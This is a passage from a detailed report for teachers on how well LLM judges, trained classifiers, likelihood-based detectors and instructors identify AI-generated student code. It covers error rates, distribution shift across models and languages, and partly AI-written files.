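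GPT-5-mini did well with the direct question and got worse with every kind of guidance, while Claude and Llama improved. GPT-3.5's results varied little across prompts only because it classified nearly everything as human-written. A teacher could not know in advance which model to use or how to phrase the question. The best result is the highest of 32 combinations of judge and prompt, so some of its lead may be luck.

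Part of GPT-5-mini's collapse may come from missing answers. In the last column, its F1 for ChatGPT's code is 0.40, but its accuracy is 0.83. With 18 human and 18 AI programs, that accuracy means about 30 right verdicts and six wrong ones. Even if all six errors were on human programs, the judge would have recognized the other 12, and F1 would be 24/30, or 0.80. The two figures are compatible only if the judge gave usable verdicts on far fewer human programs than AI ones. Djire doesn't discuss this.

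The judges also seem to recognize one style of AI code rather than AI code in general. Going by its accuracy and F1, Claude Sonnet 5, when asked to look at words first, flagged about one of the 18 human programs, about 17 of ChatGPT's 18, and only about one of the 18 from CodeWhisperer, Amazon's code-completion tool. Gemini 3 Flash, asked directly, flagged about 17 of the human programs, 17 of ChatGPT's and two of CodeWhisperer's. This may be because both judges associate AI with tidy, well-explained code, which both chatbots and careful students write.

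*Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (Leinonen and Denny, 2026) provides better evidence on false positives because it uses a large number of real student programs, written for two C exercises in a compulsory first-year engineering course at the University of Auckland. One exercise was to determine whether an array has more positive or negative numbers before its first zero, and the other was to check whether a word fits a pattern with missing letters. GPT-4o wrote 100 solutions to each exercise with each of three prompts, then judged each program ten times.

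| Source of the code | Exercise 1: judged AI | Exercise 2: judged AI |
|---|---|---|
| Students (201 and 870 programs) | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 5.3% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4o, told to write like a student | 5.1% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4o, told to include beginners' mistakes and poor style | 9.7% | 35.3% |

GPT-4o rarely flagged students' work as AI-generated, but it missed most of its own code. In a class of 200 with 20 AI submissions, it would catch one of the 20 on the first exercise and wrongly flag two students. On the second exercise, it would catch eight and wrongly flag five. Telling it to write like a student made almost no difference to detection, and deliberate mistakes made its answers to the first exercise slightly easier to detect.

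When Leinonen and Denny asked GPT-4o for a percentage instead of yes or no, it gave the average student program on the second exercise a 73% chance of being AI-generated, even though it had answered "no" for 97% of the same programs. A teacher who treated anything above 50% as suspicious would probably accuse a large part of the class.

The percentages are somewhat informative, since plain AI solutions averaged 91%. Averaged over ten answers per program, they rank AI code above student code with an AUROC of about 0.74 on the first exercise and 0.85 on the second, values derived from the effect sizes that Leinonen and Denny report. But a teacher who pastes in one program and gets "80%" can't interpret that number without running the same prompt on many programs known to be human-written.

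Here the same model wrote and judged the AI code, while a teacher's chatbot will often judge code from a different model. The results also depend on the type of work. On one-sentence answers about code readability, GPT-4o flagged 67% of the students and only 30% of its own plain answers. Leinonen and Denny mention that some instructors have made false accusations after relying on a chatbot.

### Do code detectors have a half-life?

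Djire also ran dedicated detectors on the same programs and concluded that they have a short "half-life", meaning that they stop working as new generators replace the ones they were built for. The trained classifier GPTSniffer and the perturbation test DetectCodeGPT both had an accuracy of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.00 for every generator. They had called almost every program AI-generated. (It isn't certain which perturbation detector this was, because Djire's reference for DetectCodeGPT is Xu and Sheng's paper on AIGCode Detector.)

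The detectors failed by flagging human programs. This is a serious failure, but it isn't evidence that detectors get worse as generators change, because a fixed detector gives human code the same score whatever the generator. The generators weren't new either, since the dataset dates from early 2024 at the latest and includes programs by ChatGPT, whose code GPTSniffer was trained to recognize.

The more likely cause is that the human code differed from the human code used to develop the detectors, or that the thresholds didn't suit it. GPTSniffer had already failed in this way on human code from a collection it hadn't been trained on. To show that detectors age, a researcher would have to measure how much AI code the same detector catches from models released in successive years, using the same threshold and type of exercise.

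Eighteen human-written programs are enough to show that a detector has failed completely, because one with a true false-positive rate of 10% would have practically no chance of flagging all 18. But they are far too few to show that a judge rarely flags human-written code, since a single program changes the measured false-positive rate by 5.6 percentage points. The seven results for each judge also aren't independent, because they all use the same 18 programs.

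GPTZero's accuracy and F1 in this test imply that it flagged about 15 of the 18 human programs and nearly all the AI ones, whereas Pan and colleagues had found that it classified 99% of both kinds as human. The company may have changed the product in the meantime, or GPTZero may respond differently to different kinds of code. Either way, a teacher can't assume that a commercial detector's published error rate still applies to the version on the website.

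### Instructors and teaching assistants

Teachers can't reliably judge from the code alone whether AI wrote a program, though they know their students and their course better than any detector does. Wang and colleagues gave instructors and teaching assistants 32 solutions to four assignments from first- and second-semester Java courses, 14 written by ChatGPT 3.5 and 18 by students. Ten people completed the survey.

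On average, they caught 69% of the ChatGPT solutions and flagged 22% of the students' own. Wang and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of 69%, but those two rates would make about 74% of the verdicts correct, so the accuracy figure is probably the detection rate repeated. At these rates, in a class of 200 with 20 AI submissions, they would catch 14 and wrongly suspect about 40 honest students.

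Participants' F1 scores ranged from 40% to 100%. At least one person made no mistakes, while another scored below the 61% that flagging all 32 solutions would have given. More experienced staff tended to do better, but ten participants are too few to show how much experience helps. Seven of the ten found the task very time-consuming.

The participants mentioned these cues:

- coding errors and spelling mistakes
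- a `Scanner`, the Java object that reads keyboard input, that the program never closes
- methods that the course hadn't taught or that the instructor didn't know
- placeholder text that the Eclipse editor inserts automatically
- inconsistent style, spacing and formatting

Most of these signs suggest that a student wrote the code, but a careful student removes errors, leftover editor text and uneven formatting. Methods not taught in the course suggest AI, but experienced students use them too. The unclosed `Scanner` looks like a beginner's oversight, but the example ChatGPT answer that Wang and colleagues print doesn't close its `Scanner` either.

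Teachers rarely find out how well they can spot AI-generated code, because a student who denies using AI may be telling the truth, and students who used it without raising suspicion won't come forward. Teachers could test themselves by having a colleague mix old student answers to an exercise with new AI answers and remove the names and dates. A teacher who flags four of 20 old answers has a false positive rate of 20%, about the average in this survey, and can take that into account when they next suspect a student.

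## New models, languages and kinds of assignment

A teacher who tests a detector on one assignment may get different results next term, because students may have switched to a newer model, the course may have moved from Python to Java, or a project may have replaced the short exercises. Each of these changes is a distribution shift, meaning that the code the teacher checks differs from the code the developers used to build the detector.

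### How each change causes errors

A new model changes only the AI code, so a detector with fixed settings keeps the same false-positive rate but may miss more AI code. If the detector scores each submission relative to the rest of the class, as Argus does, its false-positive rate can change too. A new language or kind of assignment also changes the human code, so both error rates can change.

| Change | Detectors most at risk | Why |
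|---|---|---|
| New model | Trained classifiers, style features, comparison with an older model's answers | They depend on the habits of particular models |
| New language | Trained classifiers, layout features, likelihood scores with a fixed threshold | Indentation, comment symbols and typical predictability differ between languages |
| Projects instead of short exercises | Trained classifiers, any score with a fixed threshold | Honest students' files get longer and gain imports, headers and comments |

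Projects also give most methods more code to work with, but a teacher still has to set a new threshold.

Suppose a detector flags any program in which more than 10% of the lines are comments (all figures are invented). On loop exercises, comments make up 0–5% of the lines in student-written programs and 15–25% in AI-generated ones, so the detector makes no errors. For the final project, the instructor requires a comment above every function. The ranges rise to 12–20% for student-written projects and 25–35% for AI-generated ones, so the detector flags every project. Raising the threshold to 22% would remove every error, because the percentage of comment lines still separates the two groups.

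The threshold that Xu, Liu and colleagues set for a 1% false-positive rate held on human files from older repositories. But in Djire's test on unfamiliar human code, GPTSniffer wrongly flagged almost every program as AI-generated.

### A new model each term

Demirok, Kutlu and Mergen (2025), in *MultiAIGCD*, took 800 problems from CodeNet, with human solutions from before 2022, and had six models solve them in Java, Python and Go. To measure the effect of a new model, they trained each classifier on code from five of the models and tested it on code from the sixth, using problems the classifier hadn't seen. The table gives F1 for the AI class. One classifier is CodeBERTa, a smaller version of CodeBERT, and the other is a support vector machine that uses OpenAI embeddings.

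| Model left out of training | CodeBERTa | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| o3-mini | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.88 |

With all six models in training, CodeBERTa scored between 0.95 and 0.98, depending on the language. Comparing the leave-one-out scores with these exaggerates the loss from omitting a model. Each leave-one-out test includes only one model's programs but all the human ones, so the same number of false positives lowers precision more. Going by the error rates with all six models in training, CodeBERTa would score about 0.86 on this mix for Llama and 0.88 for GPT-4o even after training on their code. Leaving out Llama therefore lowered the score by about 0.2 and leaving out GPT-4o didn't lower it, but a teacher can't know in advance which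 of the two next term's model will resemble.

Orel, Azizov and Nakov (2025), in *CoDet-M4*, trained classifiers on about 500,000 human and AI programs in C++, Java and Python, with AI code from five models. They then tested the classifiers on 126 programs from seven other models, some of which were different versions of the original five. The UniXcoder classifier identified 87% of these programs as AI-generated, but only two thirds of those from Amazon's CodeWhisperer. The CodeBERT classifier identified only 50% overall, although it had been right about 96% of the time on data similar to its training data. The test included no human programs, so a detector that labels every program as AI-generated would have scored 100%.

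Models from the same family may not write code in a similar style either. *AICD Bench*, a large benchmark of AI code detection, separately tested whether classifiers could identify the family of models that wrote a file. Their average macro F1 was 0.15 for models they had trained on and 0.05, about what guessing would achieve, for new models from the same families.

### A new programming language

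A change of language hurt detection far more in *MultiAIGCD*. When Demirok and colleagues trained CodeBERTa on Java and Python and tested it on Go, its F1 was 0.07, against 0.95 when the training data included Go. An F1 that low means it caught at most about 6% of the AI-generated programs. The support vector machine reached 0.31. F1 was higher when the new language was Java (0.43 to 0.79 across three classifiers) or Python (0.77 to 0.82).

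A classifier can fail in a new language because a feature that indicates AI-generated code in one language can indicate human code in another. Ispas and Nisioi found an example in the training data for SemEval-2026 Task 13, which is mostly Python. The AI programs averaged 1,053 characters overall and the human ones 600, but in C++ and Java the human programs were longer. A classifier that learned from the Python code to treat long programs as AI-generated would tend to flag honest students in a Java course.

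In the test by Orel and colleagues, UniXcoder had a macro F1 of 0.89 on four languages missing from its training data, compared with 0.59 for CodeBERT. It did best on PHP (0.96) and worst on JavaScript (0.81). The team suggests that PHP is easy because it resembles Python. *AICD Bench* reports that PHP is the hardest language and attributes this to its syntax, which differs from the rest. Because these results and explanations conflict, the similarity between two languages isn't a reliable way for a teacher to predict whether a detector will transfer.

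### A new kind of assignment

In these benchmarks, "domain" means the kind of code, such as contest solutions, research scripts or production software. Orel and colleagues had trained their classifiers on whole functions and classes, so they used short programs as the new domain. Some came from the beginners' exercises in MBPP, and the rest were blocks cut out of GitHub files. UniXcoder's macro F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.55.

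On MBPP alone, a set of beginners' exercises, it was 0.44. The detector, which had been nearly perfect elsewhere, classified 75% of these files correctly, but its recall averaged over the two classes was 0.499, no better than guessing.

*AICD Bench* compares the effects of language and domain on a much larger scale. It has 2 million files in nine languages, with AI code from 77 models. For its human-or-machine task, the researchers trained detectors on 500,000 solutions to algorithmic problems in Python, Java and C++. The million test files also include C, Go, JavaScript and other languages, as well as two new domains, research code and general-purpose software.

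| Test files | Average macro F1 | Standard deviation across detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar domain, familiar language | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Familiar domain, new language | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| New domain, familiar language | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| New domain, new language | 0.21 | 0.07 |

The averages include some very weak detectors, so the first row is low and its spread is wide. The neural classifiers recognized AI code almost perfectly when both the domain and the language were familiar. When the domain was new, it made no difference whether the language was new too. Macro F1 also depends on the proportions of human and AI files, which may vary between the rows, but that alone can't explain a drop from 0.63 to 0.20.

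The researchers also examined which tokens influenced the neural classifiers. Contest templates such as `#include` and `class Solution` had too much influence. In unfamiliar code, explanatory words like "summary", and even `//`, the comment marker in Java and C++, often led the classifiers to label human-written code as AI-generated. A classifier trained only on bare contest solutions will probably make the same mistake with a student's properly documented project.

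### How a detector can score below a coin flip

Over the whole test set, none of the 15 trained detectors beat random guessing:

| Method | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given a list of cues | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 0.57 |
| Random guessing | 0.46 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.45 |
| Calling every file human | 0.44 |
| Support vector machine on token counts (best trained detector) | 0.43 |
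| DeBERTa (best neural classifier) | 0.34 |
| CodeBERT | 0.29 |
| Six detectors that used syntax-tree features | 0.18 |

Unlike an AUROC below 0.5, a macro F1 below the score for guessing doesn't mean that a detector ranks human code as more AI-like. The reason lies in the mix of files. The scores for guessing and for calling every file human imply that about 78% of the test files were human-written. Here is what three detectors would do with 780 human and 220 AI files:

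| Detector | Human flagged | AI flagged | F1, AI class | F1, human class | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 390 | 110 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Flags everything | 780 | 220 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Flags 80% of human and 95% of AI files | 624 | 209 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The third detector can partly tell AI files from human ones, since it flags AI files more often, but it still scores below a coin flip because its threshold is far too low for this code. The six identical scores of 0.18 are what a detector would get by flagging every file, as the second row shows. The averages of 0.20 and 0.21 for new domains suggest that most of the other detectors flagged nearly every file there too.

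Some human files were flagged by every detector, and every AI file was flagged by at least one. The researchers conclude that the detectors identify AI code well but handle the variety of human code poorly. But six detectors seem to have flagged everything, and if this comparison included them, every AI file would have been flagged no matter how badly the others did. The finding about human files is stronger, because the other detectors also had to get those files wrong.

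One of those human files is a six-line Python program that reads the name of a contest and a competitor's rating, then prints "yes" or "no". It has a single `if` statement and could easily be a first-year exercise. All of these detectors flagged it, which the researchers attribute to the file containing too little evidence for a verdict. In that case, a detector designed to limit false positives would leave it unflagged.

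The support vector machine did better than the neural classifiers partly because it relied on naming habits that carry over between languages. It associated names like `answer`, `result` and `index` with AI, and `nums`, `pos` and `cur` with people. That works on contest code, where people type in a hurry, but the honest student's answer to the list exercise at the start also uses `result`.

The two Gemini scores come from a 5% sample of the test set. Gemini had no training on contest code for this task, so it had not learned patterns specific to that code. But the list of cues lowered the score of a smaller Google model, Gemma 3, from 0.58 to 0.55.

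### What helped in SemEval-2026 Task 13

SemEval set up Task 13 partly to find out whether detectors trained on programming-contest code could recognize AI-generated code in GitHub repositories. Its human-or-machine subtask drew 81 entries and had the same kind of shift between training and test data as *AICD Bench*. The 500,000 training programs were all algorithmic, with 91.5% in Python and the rest in C++ and Java. The 500,000 test files added five languages as well as research and production code. The organizers' baseline, a fine-tuned CodeBERT, had a macro F1 of 0.305.

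The better systems tried to keep their models from fitting the training data too closely. Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026) sampled the languages evenly and trained for a single pass through the data with small updates. Ispas and Nisioi used the same CodeBERT as the baseline but changed almost everything around it:

1. They trained three versions, each on two of the three languages, and used the third language to see how the model behaved on unfamiliar code.
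2. They randomly removed comments and file headers and masked numbers and strings, so that the model couldn't depend on them.
3. They split long files into overlapping pieces and combined the scores.
4. They set the threshold using the left-out languages and 1,000 programs that a simpler classifier had got wrong, with separate thresholds for individual languages.

Their score was 0.737, so the choice of model can't explain the baseline's failure. They didn't test the steps separately, so it's unclear how much each one contributed. On a labelled part of the test data, their CodeBERT system misclassified 14% of C++ and Java files, 19% of C files and 20% of JavaScript files.

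Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, show that changing only the threshold can greatly change a detector's score. They fine-tuned language models of very different sizes, and the best was Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. It scored 0.48 with the usual threshold of 0.5, and 0.70 when they flagged a file only if the model gave it a probability of 1.0 of being AI-generated. Four other models also improved, by 0.02 to 0.10. Apparently, Gemma had learned a usable difference between human and AI code, but flagged far too many unfamiliar files at the usual threshold.

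Thenmozhi D., Adithya S and colleagues (2026) also raised their score without retraining, from 0.47 to 0.56, by basing the threshold on percentiles of the detector's scores. This method is risky for a teacher because flagging the top 20% of a class of 200, for example, means flagging 40 students even if none of them used AI.

| System | Macro F1 | Place among 81 |
|---|---|---|
| *UCSC-NLP* | 0.845 | not stated |
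| Berdichevsky and colleagues | 0.789 | not stated |
| Ispas and Nisioi | 0.737 | 6th |
| Skurla and colleagues | 0.698 | 10th |
| Yotkova and colleagues (comment features and two rules) | 0.674 | top 15% |
| Thenmozhi D. and colleagues | 0.56 | not stated |
| Organizers' CodeBERT baseline | 0.305 | |

The system in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* gives UniXcoder three versions of each program: the original, a copy with all names, strings and numbers replaced by generic tokens, and a copy with ordinary text mixed in. Training penalizes differences between the predictions for the three versions, which discourages reliance on particular names. At test time, the system averages the three predictions. Its macro F1 was 0.993 on validation data and 0.845 on test data.

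The detector flagged 24% of the human files as AI-generated and missed 6% of the AI files, although the paper describes the test results as balanced between the classes. At these rates, in a class of 200 with 20 AI submissions, it would catch about 19 of them and flag about 43 honest students. The detector flagged a human file with a single line inside a function, `return sorted(arr)[:n//2]`, and passed as human an AI program that adds up a list and has chatty comments.

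The 0.845 may not be comparable with the other scores. The published *UCSC-NLP* precision and error rates fit a test set with about as many AI files as human ones. Subhiksha G and colleagues report a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.22, so for every 100 AI files in their test set, their detector flagged 88 AI files and about 310 human ones. Their test set must therefore have had at least three human files for every AI one, so the two teams can't have calculated these figures on the same files. Skurla and colleagues say the organizers hadn't released the labels for the official test set, so the *UCSC-NLP* error rates may describe another sample.

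### Testing on a course's own assignments

A course that repeats its assignments avoids most of these problems, because the language, exercise and starter code stay the same. A detector built and tested on the course's old submissions may do much better than detectors did on these benchmarks. Results on past coursework are mixed. Tokyo's detector flagged almost nothing from autumn 2022, while Göttingen's flagged 7.7% of the programs from one month before ChatGPT.

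The benchmarks may also overstate how well detectors work, because they leave out much of the shortest code. *AICD Bench* excludes files of fewer than six lines, and Orel and colleagues dropped the shortest 5% in each language. Solutions to a five-line exercise vary little, and using local data doesn't change that.

The main remaining shift for such a course is the new model. The benchmarks are little help here because none includes a model released in 2026, and *AICD Bench*, despite covering 77 models, has none from Anthropic and only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI. With little work, a teacher could have the new model write 50 answers to an old assignment, using varied prompts, and run the detector on them with its existing threshold. If it detects 45, the true detection rate for answers like these is probably between 78% and 97%. This test needs no new human-written code as long as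 the detector doesn't change.

A new assignment is harder, because no honest answers to it exist yet. The teacher can estimate the detector's errors on new assignments by training it on all the old assignments but one, measuring its errors on that one, and repeating this for each. Suppose it flags 1% of honest students on each of seven assignments and 15% on the eighth. The average is under 3%, but the worst result matters more because the next assignment could turn out like the eighth.

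If the detector misses too much of the new model's code, the teacher can retrain it with the new answers added to the training data. Retraining also changes the scores of human programs, so the old threshold may no longer give the same false-positive rate. The teacher then has to run the detector again on old submissions that weren't in its training data.

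## Rewritten, hand-edited and partly AI-written submissions

Most of the tests described so far compared programs written entirely by a person with programs written entirely by a model, but many submissions are neither. A student may ask a model to reword an AI answer, edit an AI answer by hand, or write a program and have a model complete or tidy it. Hand editing and AI completion both produce mixed-authorship code, which is written partly by a person and partly by a model.

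### How a few AI lines disappear in an average

Most detectors give a file a single score, often an average over its tokens. As an invented example, suppose human-written lines average −0.3, AI-written lines average 0.5, and the detector flags any file that averages above 0.1. If a model wrote 10 lines of a 40-line program, the file scores 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × (−0.3) = −0.10 and is not flagged. The detector would flag the file only if the model wrote more than 20 of the 40 lines.

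AI lines also become less distinctive when a model adds them to someone else's program. In this invented example, a student wrote everything up to `c += 1` and a model wrote the last three lines:

```python
def average_above(l, x):
    s = 0
    c = 0
    for v in l:
        if v > x:
            s += v
            c += 1
    if c == 0:
        return 0
    return s / c
```

The model might have called the variables `total` and `count` if it had started from scratch, but here it has to use the student's `s` and `c`, and it will usually follow the student's indentation and spacing too. If this lowers the average for AI lines from 0.5 to 0.2, the model would have to write more than 32 of the 40 lines before the detector flagged the file.

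Rewording and hand editing weaken the score by replacing names, comments and layout that the detector treats as signs of AI. The replacements in reworded code still come from a model, so the detector may flag them too, whereas a student's hand edits pull the average toward human.

### AI code reworded by a model

In *CodeMirage*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured how rewording AI-written code affects ten detectors. They took 10,000 human-written files in ten languages from a May 2022 collection of GitHub code. Ten models, including GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, each wrote a new version of every file from a summary of it. Each model then reworded its own code without changing what it did. This produced about 100,000 AI-written files and as many reworded ones.

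For each language and model, the team fitted the detectors to 700 human and 700 AI files and tested them on 300 of each. The AI test files came from the same model or from other models, with and without rewording.

Rewording lowered F1 less than switching to another model did for every detector except the likelihood scores log-rank and Binoculars. This is probably because each model reworded its own code, so much of its style remained.

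Rewording made little difference to the detection of code from GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-Coder, but it reduced detection more for reasoning models such as o3-mini, which work through a problem before answering. Most leading models now do this, so the larger drop is probably closer to what happens with the models students use.

Detection was worst on reworded code from an unfamiliar model, where F1 averaged about 0.65 to 0.70 across the detectors. Flagging every file as AI-written would score 0.67 if there were equal numbers of human and AI files. Even before rewording, the detectors generally caught less than 30% of the AI files at a 1% false-positive rate, so a teacher who insisted on few false accusations would miss most of the AI code.

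### Two adapters on one code model

*From Tokens to Files* describes a detector that Xu and colleagues designed for mixed files. They call a file "AI-involved" if a model wrote or substantially changed any part of it, however small. The detector works as follows:

1. It starts from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small open code model whose own weights stay fixed. The team trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's predictions. One adapter learned to predict the next token in 6,001 AI-written files, and the other learned to do so in the 6,001 human-written files paired with them.
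2. The model reads a submission once with each adapter. Each token's score is the log-likelihood ratio, log p(token | AI adapter) − log p(token | human adapter).
3. The average over all tokens is the first version of the file's score, the token ratio.
4. For the block score, the detector cuts the file into blocks of 8 or 16 lines and describes each block with 88 numbers, including statistics of the token scores. A small neural network reads the blocks in both directions and estimates the probability that each is AI-written. Another network does the same for single lines.
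5. The detector converts the block or line probabilities to log-odds and averages them to get an alternative score for the file.

Suppose the AI adapter gives a variable name a probability of 0.6 and the human adapter gives it 0.2 (invented figures). The token's score is log(0.6/0.2), or 1.10. A closing bracket with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98 scores only 0.01. An odd function name that the assignment requires might have a probability of 0.02 under both adapters, so it scores 0. A token counts only if the adapters disagree about it, so the ratio cancels much of what makes ordinary likelihood scores unreliable. The AI adapter's likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.52, compared with 0.84 for the ratio.

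To get AI-written files, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 turn each human file from GitHub into a specification. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash or GLM-5.2 then wrote a new file from the specification without seeing the original. The test set has 2,541 human files and 11,773 AI-involved files made in six ways.

### What the detectors caught on code from 2026 models

The table shows the percentage of AI-involved files that each detector caught at a 1% false-positive rate. The second column gives the best result from six likelihood and perturbation methods: log-rank, LRR, Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars, DetectCodeGPT and AIGCode Detector.

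| How the file was made | Best of six likelihood and perturbation methods | DroidDetect | Token ratio | 8-line blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes it from a specification | 1.0 | 67.6 | 79.4 | 74.0 |
| The same, with four models not used in training | 0.8 | 64.0 | 80.1 | 82.6 |
| AI sees a human file and rewrites all of it | 0.8 | 57.2 | 74.2 | 65.9 |
| AI refactors a human file in place | 0.5 | 20.2 | 31.3 | 30.9 |
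| AI completes a human file from its opening | 3.3 | 5.2 | 12.0 | 25.5 |
| AI fills gaps inside a human file | 1.6 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 11.2 |

Refactoring means improving how code is written without changing what it does.

Guessing would catch 1%, so the six likelihood and perturbation methods detected almost nothing. On wholly AI-written files, each had an AUROC below 0.5. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the AI code having been generated from a specification. Another possible reason is that the scoring model was trained on many of these public human files, which would make them unusually predictable. Students' programs wouldn't have been in the training data, so likelihood scores might do somewhat better in a classroom.

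DroidDetect recognized two thirds of the wholly AI-written files but was almost useless on partly AI-written ones. Its macro F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100) fell from 82.9 for files written from a specification to 43.7 for completions and 42.2 for filled gaps. A detector that labelled every file as human would score about 39 on the completion and gap-filling tests.

The new detector did better on every kind of file. Its best average over the six kinds was 48.4%, with either block size. The block score did especially well on completions and filled gaps, partly because its network was trained on files of those two kinds, while the adapters behind the token ratio were trained only on wholly human and wholly AI-written files. Even with this advantage, the 8-line block score would catch only about five of 20 AI-completed programs and two of 20 with filled gaps.

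False positives were rare overall, but the rate varied by language. The four versions of the score flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of the 19,445 human-written files from before 2022. The 16-line block score flagged 0.13% of Python files but 2.21% of C files, so a C course would need its own threshold.

Xu and colleagues call their detection rates an upper bound because they used few models and prompts. A test on the data from *Droid* supports this. The best version of their detector caught 14.5% of the AI-involved files at a 1% false-positive rate without retraining, and 94.0% after retraining on that data. Much of what it had originally learned was evidently specific to how the first set of AI files was made, so it may also miss many AI-involved files in a teacher's class, where the submissions would again be new to it.

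### Is it the amount of AI code or the imitation?

Detection improved as the share of AI-written lines rose, but by less than expected from averaging alone. The next table combines the refactored files, the completions and the filled gaps.

| Share of lines that AI wrote | Caught by token ratio | Caught by 8-line blocks |
|---|---|---|
| under 20% | 11% | 11% |
| 20–40% | 18% | 19% |
| 40–60% | 18% | 22% |
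| 60–80% | 23% | 35% |
| 80% or more | 27% | 48% |

The token ratio detected only 27% of the files in which a model had written at least 80% of the lines, compared with nearly 80% of the files a model wrote from a specification. The few remaining human lines are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Xu and colleagues tried to separate the two effects on completions and filled gaps. Averaged over the whole file, the token ratio had an AUROC of 0.66. To remove the dilution, they then scored only the AI-written passages and compared them with the same lines in the human originals. AUROC rose to 0.76, still far below the 0.96 for files written from a specification, so averaging explains about a third of the loss. The rest probably comes from the model imitating the surrounding code and from the shortness of the passages, since a few lines contain little evidence. AUROC was 0.89 for passages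 of 25 lines or more and 0.56, close to guessing, for passages of four lines or fewer.

Detection may also depend on how closely the model imitates the human code it is given. The token ratio caught the refactored files most often, even though AI wrote only 33% of their lines, compared with 52% in the completions and 45% in the files with filled gaps. This result does not fit the team's conclusion that detection gets harder as more human text survives. Refactoring a program means changing how it is written, so a model probably introduces more of its own style when it refactors than when it continues or fills in someone else's code.

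Many teachers would consider it a lesser offence to have AI tidy a finished program than to have it write the missing half, but tidying is easier to detect.

### Marking individual lines

A detector that marked the AI-written lines would avoid the averaging problem and show a teacher where to look. The line score identifies these lines well only when the AI passage is long. The last two columns are calculated from the F1, recall and AI share that Xu and colleagues report.

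| Kind of file | Lines that AI wrote | AI lines marked | Marked lines that are AI | Human lines marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed by AI | 52% | 91% | 80% | 24% |
| Gaps filled by AI | 45% | 55% | 63% | 27% |
| Refactored by AI | 33% | 61% | 39% | 47% |

In the completed files, the AI part was one long passage at the end. In the refactored files, the typical AI passage was two lines long, and the detector also marked nearly half of the human-written lines as AI-written. Of the lines it marked, 39% were AI-written, compared with 33% of all lines in those files.

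The line score marked 17% of lines as AI-written in the pre-2022 files, which were written entirely by people. At that rate, an honest student's 40-line program would have about seven marked lines. A teacher might well take these as proof of AI use, although the same detector flags fewer than 1% of such files as a whole. The false-positive rate for 8-line blocks was 9.9%.

In *HybridCodeAuthorship*, Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026) provide a separate test of line-level detection, using 4,196 human-written Python files from GitHub and three models (Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-OSS-120B). A model chose parts of a file, replaced each with a comment describing what the code should do, and wrote new code from the comments. The researchers labelled every line that differed from the original as AI. They left a random 10% of the files untouched. AI-written code made up 17% of the 2.8 million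 lines.

They gave single lines to two existing detectors, starting with DroidDetect. On lines with more than trivial content, DroidDetect marked nearly everything as AI-written. It found about 99% of the AI lines, but only 6% to 27% of the lines it marked were AI-written, depending on the model. It was built to judge whole files, so a single line probably gave it too little information.

Patterson and colleagues report that AIGCode Detector did much better, with an F1 of up to 0.56. But the comparison seems to mix scores for a single class with averages over the human and AI classes. In one test the detector has a precision of 0.51, a recall of 0.56 and an F1 of 0.43. This is possible for averages but not for a single class, where F1 always lies between precision and recall. If the detector's scores are averages, its line-level recall of 0.53 to 0.57 is only slightly better than the 0.50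 that guessing would give.

Xu and colleagues used the same benchmark, fixed the false-positive rate at 1%, and scored each unbroken run of lines by one author as a unit. AIGCode Detector caught 1.4% of the AI runs, DroidDetect 2.6%, and their own line score 10.6%. They also report an F1 of 0.625, at a different threshold, as an improvement on the earlier 0.56. However, human and AI runs alternate within a file, so about half of all runs are AI-written, and labeling every run as AI-written would give an F1 of about 0.67.

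Patterson and colleagues modeled their benchmark on how professional programmers use coding assistants. Students who accept an editor's suggestions a line or two at a time would produce similar files. On this evidence, no detector can identify which lines in such a file came from the editor.

### AI code edited by the student

None of these studies had students edit AI code. Guo and colleagues and Patterson and colleagues used models to make every change, and *From Tokens to Files* did the same for its mixed files. Their results therefore don't show how much a student would have to edit an AI answer before a detector stopped flagging it.

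Automated changes give a rough idea of which edits matter. Xu and colleagues removed all indentation and blank lines from their test files and reduced other spacing to single spaces. The token ratio's average AUROC fell only from 0.84 to 0.80, so reformatting an AI answer would probably make little difference to this detector. Comments mattered far more. Leaving them out of the calculation lowered AUROC by the same amount, but the share of AI-involved files caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 47% to 21%. Ye and colleagues found that renaming identifiers can matter as well.

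These experiments change one feature throughout a file. A student is more likely to make a few uneven changes, such as renaming two variables, adding a debugging print statement, and deleting a check that the course hasn't covered. Results for AI completions are also a poor guide to edited AI answers, because in a completion the model adapted to human code already in the file. When a student edits an AI answer, the lines left alone keep the model's names and layout, so an edited answer is probably easier to detect than a completed file with the same share of AI lines.

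A direct test would be simple to run in a course that saves students' code at every compilation, as Purdue's does. Volunteers could start from an AI answer and change it until they felt they understood it. Scoring every saved version against a fixed threshold would show how quickly the detection rate falls. It would also show whether a flag disappears only after a student has done substantial work, in which case the detector's failure to flag the final version might matter less to the teacher.

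### A student's own program, tidied by AI

A detector can also flag a program that a student wrote before asking a model to improve the names or simplify a loop. The closest match to this case is the human-written files that AI refactored. The 16-line block score flagged 32.3% of these files at a threshold that flags 1% of untouched human files.

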